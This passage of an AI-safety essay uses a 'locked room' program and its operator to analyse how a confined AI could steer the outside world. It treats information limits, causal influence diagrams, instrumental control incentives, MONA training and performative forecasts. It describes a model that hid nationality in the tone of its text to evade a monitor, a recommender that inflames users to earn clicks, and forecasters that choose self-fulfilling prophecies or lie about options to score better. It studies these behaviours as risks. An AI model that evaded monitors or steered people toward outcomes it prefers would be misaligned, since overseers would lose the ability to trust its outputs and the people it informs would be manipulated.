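Now suppose the program knows s exactly, but the operator will turn the dial only 0 or 4 notches. The program can succeed only if the dial starts at 0 or 4, so its chance is 1/4. If the operator will turn it 0, 2, 4 or 6 notches, four starting positions work and the chance is 1/2. The number of possible turns limits success just as the number of possible clues does, and the smaller number sets the limit.

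A program may fail to reach even that limit if what it knows doesn't help it choose among the outputs it can send. Suppose it can order only 0 or 4 notches and learns whether s is below 4. It prints 0 if s is below 4 and 4 otherwise, which succeeds from positions 0 and 4. Knowing s exactly would take two more bits and would not let it succeed from any more positions.

If the program is instead told whether s is even, it also receives exactly one bit. When s is odd, neither turn can bring the dial to 0. When s is even, each turn works from one of the four remaining positions, so both are equally likely to succeed. The program's chance is ½ × ¼ = 1/8, the same as with no clue. With a free choice of turns, this clue would have raised its chance as much as the other clue.

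Mestel describes a measure of information that captures the difference. It compares the best average payoff with and without the clue, given the available actions. A theorem he quotes implies that a clue with two possible values can at most double the payoff. Learning whether s is below 4 doubles the program's chance. Learning whether s is even leaves that chance unchanged, and *Self-Defense* (2024), a paper on hiding which websites people visit, counts this factor of 1 as no leakage.

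The same clue and channel are much more useful when the goal is less precise. If the goal is only for the dial to end somewhere from 0 to 3, the program can succeed every morning by learning whether s is below 4, then ordering 0 notches if it is and 4 if it isn't. Without the clue, it would succeed half the time.

### An operator who doesn't always comply

If the program knows s and can order any turn, but the operator follows the slip only 60% of the time and otherwise turns the dial at random, the chance of success is

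0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.65.

The result is the same if the operator leaves the dial alone instead of turning it at random, as long as the decision to ignore the slip is independent of s. If the program's goal were 5, the dial would still end at 0 on 5% of mornings by chance. The program's goal therefore changes the probability of a 0 by 60 percentage points, which equals the compliance rate.

Unreliable knowledge has the same effect as an unreliable operator. Let f be the compliance rate, and suppose the program's information about s is correct with probability r and otherwise a random number. Then

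chance of success = 1/8 + 7/8 × f × r.

With f and r both at 60%, the chance is 0.44. Because the two rates multiply, if the agent knows nothing or the operator never complies, raising the other rate doesn't help, even to 100%.

The 60% is only an assumption, and experiments on AI advice don't support any single figure. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio and received an AI recommendation. Those who started 10 points further from the recommendation finished about 9 points further from it, which suggests that most hardly moved. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donated no differently whether they had advice from an AI, a human or neither.

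Stated trust may not predict whether a particular person will comply. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that advise on cybersecurity policy, five people who reported low trust ignored the advice, but four who reported very low trust still completed the task.

### Learning from repeated tries

Suppose the operator complies fully again, the program can order any turn, and someone resets the dial to the same unknown s every morning. The program prints 0 on the first day and receives a report that the dial ended at 5. This reveals that s is 5, so the program can print 3 every day from then on. It gets its first success by the second morning.

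If the reports say only "hit" or "miss", the program has to work through the eight numbers. The right one is equally likely to be the first, the second or any other, so the first hit takes

(1 + 2 + … + 8) / 8 = 4.5 tries on average.

This requires memory. A program that kept no record of what it had already printed and chose at random each morning would need eight tries on average. The starting position must also stay the same. If it changes at random every night, the program's chance of success is 1/8 each day, even with a full report on the previous day's outcome.

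Feedback also cannot make up for a missing action. If the operator will turn the dial only 0 or 4 notches, the program will never succeed from six of the eight starting positions, no matter how many reports it receives.

An unreliable operator makes the orders less effective and the reports harder to interpret. Suppose the operator again complies 60% of the time, and the program doesn't see how far the operator turned the dial. After one full report, the program can calculate s by assuming that the operator followed the slip, but the result will be right only 65% of the time. If the program acts on that result the next morning, its chance of success is 44%. If the reports give only "hit" or "miss", one miss lowers the probability that the printed number was right from 12.5% to 5%, so the program can't rule that number out.

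### What the calculation leaves out

The dial is stable, so missing by one notch today doesn't cause a bigger miss tomorrow, and a program with no information does no harm by guessing. In an unstable system, the chance of success on one morning would be a poor measure of control, because the program would also have to keep each error small enough to correct at the next step.

The calculation also assumes that the operator understands the slip. Suppose the program knows s and the operator always complies but turns the dial backwards. A program that doesn't know this will still print 8 − s, and the dial will end at 2s (mod 8). That is 0 only if the dial started at 0 or 4, so the chance of success falls from 1 to 1/4. A 60% compliance rate doesn't capture a consistent mistake like this, because it describes random disobedience.

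Finally, the calculation does not model the operator's goals. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control requires an ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, a sufficient variety of responses, and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned. The operator in the dial example is one of these subsystems, but the calculation uses a single compliance rate in place of the operator's goals.

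A strategic operator would consider why the program printed a particular number. Suppose the operator can't see the dial but knows that the program can, and that it is aiming for 0. If the slip says 3, the operator can infer that the dial is at 5. An operator who wants a 2 can then turn the dial 5 notches. As long as the program keeps printing the number that would lead to 0, this operator will get a 2 every time instead.

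The program could stop giving this information away by printing random numbers. If the operator only wants to avoid 0, this guarantees the program a 1/8 chance, since the operator no longer learns anything about s. The operator can also limit the program to a 1/8 chance by ignoring the slip and turning the dial by a random amount. The program then does no better than it would without a printer, even if it knows s completely and can print anything it chooses. An operator who can see the dial can prevent a 0 every time.

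## When an agent has an incentive to steer the outside

In the dial example, the program was assumed to want a 0. But a program could have all the information it needs, a printer and an obedient operator, and still have no reason to prefer one dial position to another. Whether it has a reason depends on whether the dial affects its reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that incentives help predict what a system will do even if nobody fully understands how it works inside.

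### Decisions, rewards and everything else

The usual tool for finding incentives is the causal influence diagram, a causal graph with three kinds of node.

| Node | What it stands for | In the locked room |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Something the agent chooses | The word on the slip |
| Utility | A number the agent tries to make as large as possible | The program's reward |
| Chance | Any other variable | The question, the operator's action, the bridge |

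An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. In the locked room, such an arrow runs from the question to the word on the slip.

Chance and utility nodes have equations, like the variables in any causal graph. A decision node has none until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for what to do given what it observes. An optimal policy maximizes expected reward.

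Decision analysts traditionally drew influence diagrams to help people make better choices. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict what a machine-learning system will do if training makes it very good at earning its reward.

### What would the agent like to control?

Suppose a wizard offered to let the agent decide how some variable X behaves. X has positive value of control if the agent could expect more reward with this help than without it:

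max over π and g of E(U with g as X's equation) > max over π of E(U).

Here U is the total reward, π is the agent's policy and g is any new equation for X that uses the same inputs as the old one.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Its reward is the person's fitness, and it sees a step count from a fitness tracker. The system would benefit from controlling the person's physical activity, because activity improves fitness. It would also benefit from controlling the tracker's firmware, because a more accurate step count would lead to better recommendations. But it would gain nothing from controlling the tracker's estimate of walking distance. The tracker calculates that estimate from the step count, so it adds no information and an optimal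 system ignores it.

The graph shows which variables could have value of control. A variable X can have positive value of control only if a directed path still leads from X to a utility node after we delete every arrow that brings the agent information it has no use for.

This is a poor guide to what an agent will try to do, because an agent can't set any variable it likes. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it has no way to cause it.

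### The instrumental control incentive

A better guide takes into account both what is useful to the agent and what its decision can affect. Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects the results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, we can imagine that the lecture stays offline but attendance drops to what it would have been if the lecture were online. Any change in the test results must then come from attendance.

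This kind of hypothetical is called a nested counterfactual. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the decision were d. Let U_{X_d} be the reward if X had that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The decision in effect has two copies, one that acts only through X and one that acts through everything else.

The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, there is some observation o and some alternative decision d for which

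E(U_{X_d} | o) ≠ E(U | o).

In words, changing the decision would change the expected reward even if the change could act only through X.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision allows such an incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path

decision → … → X → … → utility.

For the first half of the proof, suppose there is no such path. Then either no path leads from the decision to X, so X_d is the same for every d, or no path leads from X to a utility node, so the reward doesn't change even if X_d does. The two expected rewards are equal in both cases, so there is no incentive.

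Now suppose that there is such a path. Each variable after the decision copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. The decision can be 0 or 1, and the reward at the end of the path equals the decision. The only optimal decision is therefore 1, which earns a reward of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a decision of 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and the reward would be 0. The two sides of the formula differ, so at least one model with this graph contains the incentive.

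If there is no path, the agent has no incentive to steer the outside, whatever the equations are, but a path shows only that some equations would create that incentive.

### A worked example

Suppose a program prints an answer D, which is 0 or 1, and an operator reads it. An outside event X then happens with probability 0.9 if D is 1 and 0.1 if D is 0. The program gets a reward of 1 if X happens and 0 otherwise.

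The program's best answer is 1, which earns 0.9 on average. If X behaved as it would after an answer of 0, the average would be 0.1. The two averages differ, so the program has an instrumental control incentive on X. An outside intervention that made X certain would raise the average reward from 0.9 to 1.

Now suppose the designers change the reward. The program earns 1 for printing 1 and nothing for printing 0, and it receives the reward before anyone reads the slip. The answer affects X as much as before. But if the program printed 1 and X behaved as it would have after a 0, the program would still have its reward of 1. No path leads from X to the reward any more, so the program no longer has an incentive to steer X.

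Both programs print 1 every time, and X happens 90% of the time with each, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. The difference appears if the operator swaps responses to the two answers and the programs have that information.

| What earns the reward | Answer before the swap | Chance of X | Answer after the swap | Chance of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X happening | 1 | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Printing 1 | 1 | 90% | 1 | 10% |

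The program with the incentive adapts to keep X likely, while the other program has no reason to adapt and so fails the robustness test for control over X. Whoever decided that "1" should earn the reward also made X likely, perhaps without realising it.

Under the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), only the first program would intend X. The definition includes anything that helps an agent reach its final goal and excludes accidental side effects. The paper contrasts this with indirect intent, a broader legal notion that also covers side effects that are almost certain. At 90%, the second program's effect on X is arguably close to almost certain, so removing the incentive doesn't make the program harmless if X is a bad outcome.

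### Ability and interest

An agent can be able to affect a variable without having any interest in doing so, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the footbridge program earns a reward if the town builds the bridge.

| | It affects the program's reward | It doesn't affect the program's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The program's answer affects it | The council's vote | The ferry's income once the bridge opens |
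| The program's answer doesn't affect it | The town's savings before anyone asked the question | The score in last week's football match |

The program has an instrumental control incentive only on variables that its answer can affect and that affect how well it achieves its goal, such as the council's vote. The ferry may go out of business because of the answer, but this would be a side effect, since it doesn't help the program achieve its goal. The program would do better if the town had saved more money, but its answer can't change what the town has already saved.

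The main example in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper is an algorithm that chooses posts for a social media user and earns a reward for clicks. It uses a model of the user's original opinions. The posts change those opinions, and the changed opinions affect what the user clicks on. The original opinions have value of control, because a user who arrived with more predictable tastes would be easier to please. But no choice of posts can alter what the user thought before seeing them, so the algorithm has no instrumental control incentive on the original opinions. It does have one on the changed opinions. For instance, if emotional users are easier to predict, it may earn more clicks by showing posts that make people emotional.

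The designers can remove this incentive by rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model of the user's original preferences to make the predictions. The posts still change people's opinions, but those changes no longer increase the algorithm's reward. The predictions mustn't include the effects of earlier posts, or the incentive would return. One way to ensure this is to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

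Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive to steer one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. If the posts with the most predicted clicks are also the ones that make people angriest, the redesigned algorithm will make people angry, just as it would if it were rewarded for doing so.

An Oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts has both the ability and the incentive to steer the outside world when people act on its predictions. Designers of confined agents can try to remove either one. The counterfactual Oracle removes one or the other on each question, and Boxed Myopic AI cuts the path from the outside world to the agent's reward.

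### What the diagram leaves out

The criterion doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 0, and the program earns 1 for answering correctly plus a bonus of b if X happens. With the original probabilities, the average rewards are

1 + 0.1b for printing 0, and 0.9b for printing 1.

The false answer earns more reward only if the bonus b is more than 1.25. With a bonus of 0.01, there is still an incentive on X under the definition, because X affects the reward, but an optimal program always tells the truth. With a bonus of 100, an optimal program always lies. The graph is the same in both cases, so a designer needs the numbers to tell which program they have.

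A path can also exist without any incentive, as when the effects of two paths cancel. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs can overestimate incentives for this reason. They suggest that such cases are rare, because a related theorem shows that almost all choices of probabilities produce a statistical dependence wherever the graph permits one.

A more serious problem is that the graph may be wrong. Designers who believe that nobody reads the answers before grading will draw no path from the outside to the reward. But if the grader has heard that the town built the bridge, there may be one. The 2021 paper notes that designers often know the causal structure because they chose it, but this helps less with effects they never intended. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make it run arbitrary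 code. An agent playing for points could in principle use this to change its own score.

Value of control is useful here, even though it assumes a hypothetical power to set variables. It identifies the variables an agent would benefit from influencing if it turned out to have an ability the designers had missed, so they can see what to protect. If the designers are unsure of the causal graph, they can also draw several versions and check the incentives in each.

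An agent's beliefs may not match the correct causal graph. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes an economic model of a salesperson who doesn't realise that cold calling affects the firm's reputation. The salesperson overestimates how well cold calling pays, so an employer can get them to do it when they would otherwise decide it wasn't worth doing. A mistake can also remove an incentive that the real graph allows. This is the idea behind SilentCal's Oracle, which falsely believes that its answers affect nothing.

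The diagrams also represent the agent as following causal decision theory, so they leave out an evidential decision theorist's reason for cooperating with a distant copy of itself.

### More than one decision

The 2021 theorem covers a single decision, but that decision can represent the choice of a whole policy. Fixing how the agent will make later decisions can also sometimes reduce a series of decisions to a single one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first complete graphical test for diagrams with several decisions, but it covers only what an agent would benefit from knowing and leaves instrumental control incentives to future work.

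*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the existing criterion to each step of a longer task. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to reward at any later step, so at each step the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. The paper's training method, also called MONA, counts only the reward for the current step, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. This removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of the current step.

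Farquhar and colleagues tested this on language models that handled invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

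With ordinary training, the model learned to describe applicants more or less favourably depending on their nationality, and then to base its loan decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the model's performance fell sharply under ordinary training but did not change under MONA. The rewritten text affected the loan decision under both methods, but only ordinary training rewarded the model's rewriting for its effect on that decision.

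In another version, the researchers kept MONA but had a second model, which no longer learned, make a loan decision from the rewritten text, and they used the result as the text's score. This restored the path from the text through the decision to the reward, and the first model went back to encoding nationality.

Other recent work adds more decision-makers. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces this approach to Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, who gave each agent in a diagram its own decision and utility nodes. An operator who tries to outguess the program, like the one with the dial, needs a decision node because a chance node can't represent a strategy. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) also allows for uncertainty about the causal structure of the game.

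*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses diagrams that pair every variable with a second one representing the rule that determines its value. Researchers can use these diagrams to study how the agent's policy would change if someone changed the rule for its reward, which is similar to the changed-goal test.

### What trained models may do instead

A causal influence diagram predicts what an optimal agent would do, but a trained model may not be optimal. Farquhar and colleagues found this out by accident. In one run of the loan experiment with ordinary training, they reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which in effect rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. An optimal agent would have mentioned it, but the model still left it out and encoded it in the tone, probably because it tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

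A model might likewise have learned from earlier training to push its users towards certain decisions, and keep doing so after its designers removed every path from those decisions to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. It doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is absent, and a model whose developers have given it a "character" may pursue aims that this training never encouraged.

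Nobody can specify the utility node for a model whose aims are unknown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose an action that widens the range of outcomes it can bring about. This gives some reason to expect a confined agent with unknown goals to value influence over the outside, but the probability could be only slightly above 50%, and training doesn't pick goals at random.

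A promised reward is also easy to confuse with a real one. Suppose an operator tells a language model that it will earn points for accurate answers, but the points are never used for anything. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that such a promise has no guaranteed effect, because it leaves the model's options and real payoffs unchanged. Any effect depends on how sensitive the model is to the wording of its prompt. A diagram with the points as its utility node could therefore give badly wrong predictions of what the model will do.

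In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language models draw the diagrams themselves. The model lists its possible actions, its objectives and the relevant outside factors, then consults the diagram as it works and revises it as it learns more. People can inspect the diagram, which may also reveal a side effect that the model would otherwise have overlooked. But the objectives the model writes down may not be the ones that drive its behaviour.

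Researchers can also test for an aim directly. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) does this by fixing an outcome and checking whether the model changes what it does. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model tells them to call an ambulance. If it gives different advice once the user says an ambulance is already coming, it intended the user to call one.

In the worked example, a researcher could tell each program that X will happen whatever it prints. The program that earns its reward from X would no longer have an incentive to print 1, while the other still would. But the first program may still print 1, since both outputs now earn it the same reward. To get a clearer result, the researcher could add a small penalty for printing 1. The first program would then switch to 0, and the second would keep printing 1 as long as the penalty was smaller than its reward.

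## Forecasts that change what they forecast

An Oracle that only makes forecasts can still change the outside world, because people act on its predictions. Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is performative because saying it is the act of apologising.

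Performative forecasts are common. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a hospital's model rates a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home.

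Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how strong such effects can be. They were writing about firms that run digital platforms, but the definition applies to any forecaster:

performative power = max over possible actions of the average change in what people do.

The measure averages over everyone affected and takes the maximum over everything the forecaster could publish. *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies it to how much a platform could change traffic patterns by changing its published forecasts. Competition can reduce this power. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none.

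Performative power measures influence, not control. A platform could have a lot of it without knowing which forecast sends drivers where.

### When only one forecast comes true

Suppose the program in the locked room can print a number, and the operator publishes it as a forecast of turnout in a local election. A high forecast makes the election seem important, so more people vote. If the forecast is f per cent, turnout is

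20 + 0.6f per cent.

A forecast of 80% leads to a turnout of 68%, and a forecast of 20% leads to 32%. Only a forecast of 50% comes true. Printing 0% or 100% instead of 50% would change turnout by 30 percentage points. If a higher forecast never discourages anyone from voting, the program's performative power is 30 people in every 100.

A forecast that matches what happens after people have read it is called a fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty. By this standard, an honest program has plenty of influence over turnout but no choice about how to use it. It must print 50 whether its goal is high or low turnout, so it fails the changed-goal test. A program whose goal is high turnout could print 100 and get 80, but anyone who counted the votes would see the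 forecast was 20 points too high.

Only one fixed point exists here because each extra point on the forecast adds just 0.6 points to turnout. This also makes the honest forecast easy to find. If the program starts at 80 and prints each turnout as its next forecast, it prints 68, then 60.8, then 56.5, getting closer to 50 each time.

### When several forecasts come true

Stronger reactions can produce several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast probability is p, the actual probability is

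p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The term after the minus sign is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three forecasts come true. The table's last column shows the average squared error, a common score for forecasts. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't.

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
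| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Choosing between forecasts of 10% and 90% takes one bit, and it changes the chance of a run by 80 percentage points. About 0.53 bits of the choice reach the outcome, because the bank sometimes survives after the high forecast and sometimes fails after the low one. Unlike the program that exaggerates turnout, an AI trying to cause a run doesn't have to say anything false, because either forecast would prove accurate. Both forecasts also have the same average error, so nobody could detect the AI's preference by checking its record.

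The table separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- A forecast is accurate if it matches what happens once people have read it, as 10%, 60% and 90% do.
- It is performatively stable if a forecaster that retrained on the resulting data would have no reason to change it.
- It brings about a preferred outcome if it makes that outcome as likely as any forecast could. For someone who wants a run, that forecast is 100%.

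For a single probability, with a suitable scoring rule, a forecast is accurate exactly when it is stable, meaning that retraining on the resulting outcomes leaves it unchanged. Accuracy and stability can differ when the forecaster has to use a simple model. Suppose it must publish the same turnout forecast, f, for two towns, where turnout is 10 + 0.6f in one and 30 + 0.6f in the other. A forecast of 50 leads to turnouts of 40 and 60. Their average is 50, so retraining leaves the forecast unchanged although it is wrong in both towns.

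A forecast can also be stable in this sense even when small errors grow. If the newspaper publishes 61% instead of 60%, the chance of a run rises to about 61.2%, and repeated updates move the forecast up to 90%. A forecast that starts slightly below 60% falls to 10% in the same way.

### Why a good score can reward a bad forecast

The forecast with the lowest error in the table is 100%, even though it isn't accurate. An AI that optimized only for its score would therefore announce that a run is certain, making one very likely, because near-certain events are easier to predict. Such a forecast is called performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest average error once people have reacted to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

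Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster that can't affect the outcome gets the best average score by reporting its true beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the forecaster does affect the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule can reward inaccurate forecasts. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point (a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it), unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

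For events with two possible outcomes, designers who know a limit on how strongly people react to a forecast can build a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as they like. But the rule has to penalise errors at some probabilities enormously more than the same errors at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this accuracy. Even where such rules work, they favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point (a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it), so a forecaster that maximised its score would still have a reason to prefer one future to another.

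### When no forecast comes true

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic with no fixed point, meaning that no forecast stays accurate once the authorities respond to it. If the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%, they impose social distancing and the outbreak stays small. If it is 50% or lower, they do nothing and a large outbreak follows.

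No forecast would be accurate in this case, so an honest forecaster can't give one. A dishonest forecaster can still completely control whether the outbreak happens, because publishing 90% always prevents it and publishing 10% always causes it. How much a forecaster can steer the outcome therefore doesn't depend on whether its forecasts can come true.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that an accurate public forecast can still exist. Their proofs used fixed-point theorems, which require people's reactions to change smoothly as the forecast changes. The authorities in the epidemic example switch abruptly at 50%, so the theorems don't apply.

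Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can avoid the problem by randomising. Suppose the forecaster in the epidemic example tosses a coin and prints either 50% or a figure very slightly above it. A large outbreak follows the first forecast and a small one follows the second, so a large outbreak happens half the time, matching the forecasts. The forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as predicted, as long as 50% and 50.001% count as the same forecast. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make calibrated forecasts however people react.

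### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo also shows that these forecasts can be useless. Suppose an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. Again, no single forecast matches the resulting probability, and again a forecaster can pass the calibration tests by switching at random between 50% and slightly more. The event then happens about half the time, and the average squared error is 0.25, which equals the event's variance, so the forecasts explain none of that variance. No fixed forecast has a larger average squared error in this example.

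A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and a forecast of 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. Either forecast would cut the error to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasts aren't enough, and that a good forecaster should use its ability to steer the outcome.

The designers of a confined agent would want to prevent this behaviour. The two extreme forecasts have equally low errors, so an agent that chose between them would almost completely control whether the event happened. A more predictable outcome isn't necessarily a better one. If the event is a patient's death, a forecast that leaves its probability at 50% is less accurate than one that raises it to 99%, but much better for the patient.

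A forecaster can improve its accuracy by steering only if it has enough performative power. Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, which means fitting a model to existing data, from steering, which means changing people's behaviour so that the model fits better. They prove that the possible gain from steering shrinks as performative power falls. A weather forecaster can hardly affect whether it rains, so it can improve its forecasts only by learning.

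### Does ordinary training reward steering?

A forecaster could make its predictions more accurate by steering events, yet its training might never teach it to do so. In ordinary training, a model predicts events from a fixed set of records, and an algorithm adjusts it to reduce its errors. If the records include a bank failure in 1931, no prediction the model makes during training can change that outcome, so training doesn't reward steering.

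Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a proposal on this fact in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train a forecaster only on fixed data, and never reward or select it for what happens after people read its forecasts. Developers couldn't even choose between two versions by comparing their accuracy in use. The results of its forecasts could enter the training data for a later model, but only as ordinary records.

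Retraining of this kind creates a loop, since later models learn from events that earlier forecasts influenced. But each model still treats those events as unaffected by its own forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, such loops lead to a fixed point, and that the starting forecast determines which one. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts at 55% ends up at 10%, and one that starts at 65% ends up at 90%. The forecasts have a large effect on the bank, but the forecaster hasn't chosen that effect to serve a goal.

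Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways in which steering could arise anyway:

- The model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one it expects to score best.
- Something other than the training algorithm might select for steering. For example, if several newspapers use different models and readers prefer the one with the best record, a model that announces certain bank runs may win.
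- A model trained only on history might have learned to pursue accuracy in general, and might do so by steering once it can affect events.
- Developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argued earlier for the kind of forecaster Bengio and colleagues propose, concedes that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. It also warns that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

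Bengio and colleagues reply that dangerous forecasters are rare and that training has no reason to find them. They prove that

probability of a dangerous forecaster ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of forecasters that are dangerous at any given level of accuracy, before training favours some over others. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of training producing a dangerous forecaster would be at most one in 10,000. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but it doesn't measure either for a real system. C might be large if a model did learn to pursue accuracy in general.

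The argument also concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. One forecast can be enough to cause a bank run, and a forecast of 90% isn't an error. Bengio and colleagues therefore have separate software, rather than the forecaster, choose between fixed points by following written rules that people can inspect. One rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, which in this case is 10%. The choice still affects the bank, but it is made by the people who wrote the rule.

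In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) suggests removing the choice by having the Oracle report a range. Suppose the chance of a run would be 40% if the newspaper published nothing. A forecast of 40% would lower the chance to 35.5%, and repeated updates would bring it down to 10%. Under one version of Heitzig's rule, the newspaper would publish "10% to 40%". This assumes that readers' reaction to a range falls between their reactions to the individual figures in it.

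The range still influences depositors, but the Oracle cannot choose it. However, someone has to choose the rule. Another version includes every fixed point, which here would give a range of 10% to 90%. That treats all the possible outcomes alike but gives depositors very little information.

### Forecasts conditional on the response

A different remedy is to ask what will happen under each possible response. In the epidemic example, the forecaster could predict a large outbreak without social distancing and a small one with it. Both predictions are true whatever the authorities do after reading them.

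This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the authorities' decision, so once we specify the decision, the forecast makes no further difference. Boeken and colleagues prove that the causal graph alone guarantees that an accurate conditional forecast exists only when the response blocks every path between the forecast and the outcome. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home without being told to, it has a second path to the outbreak, and the forecaster must also account for their behaviour.

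Descriptions of the responses must also be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but doesn't specify a dish. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant could lead them to order something cheap there, which might make the forecast come true.

Conditional forecasts create another opportunity to steer, because people usually choose only one response and never test the forecasts for the others. Suppose a town asks which of two contractors is more likely to finish a footbridge on time. The true chances are 50% for contractor A and 25% for contractor B, and the town hires whichever has the better forecast. (The figures come from an example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which both Hudson and Boeken and colleagues use.)

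| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Town hires | Chance of finishing on time | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | 0.19 |

The forecaster gets a better score by lying about A, because B's failure is easier to predict. The forecast for B is accurate, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is a single forecaster and the town always takes the option that looks best.

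Boeken and colleagues offer two ways around the result. The town could reward the forecaster according to how well the town's decision turns out. This requires the town to specify exactly what it wants, and it gives the forecaster a control incentive on the bridge. Alternatively, the town could penalise only the error that comes from a wrong forecast, and ignore the error that comes from the event being hard to predict. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering the town towards B. But to separate the two kinds of error, the town has to observe several similar cases, which it can't do for a single footbridge.

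### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's solution is to consult at least two forecasters and score each one relative to the others. With two, each forecaster's score is its rival's error minus its own, so the scores always add up to zero and the competition is zero-sum. If one forecaster steers the town towards the contractor who is easier to predict, both errors fall equally and neither forecaster gains.

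Suppose the town believes whichever forecast is more favourable to each contractor. If the first forecaster says 20% for A and the second truthfully says 50%, the town still hires A. The first forecaster's average error is then 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so the first loses 0.09 by lying. If both say 20%, the town hires B and both score zero, but either could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. A forecaster who instead got B hired by exaggerating its chance to 80% would lose about 0.30 to an honest rival.

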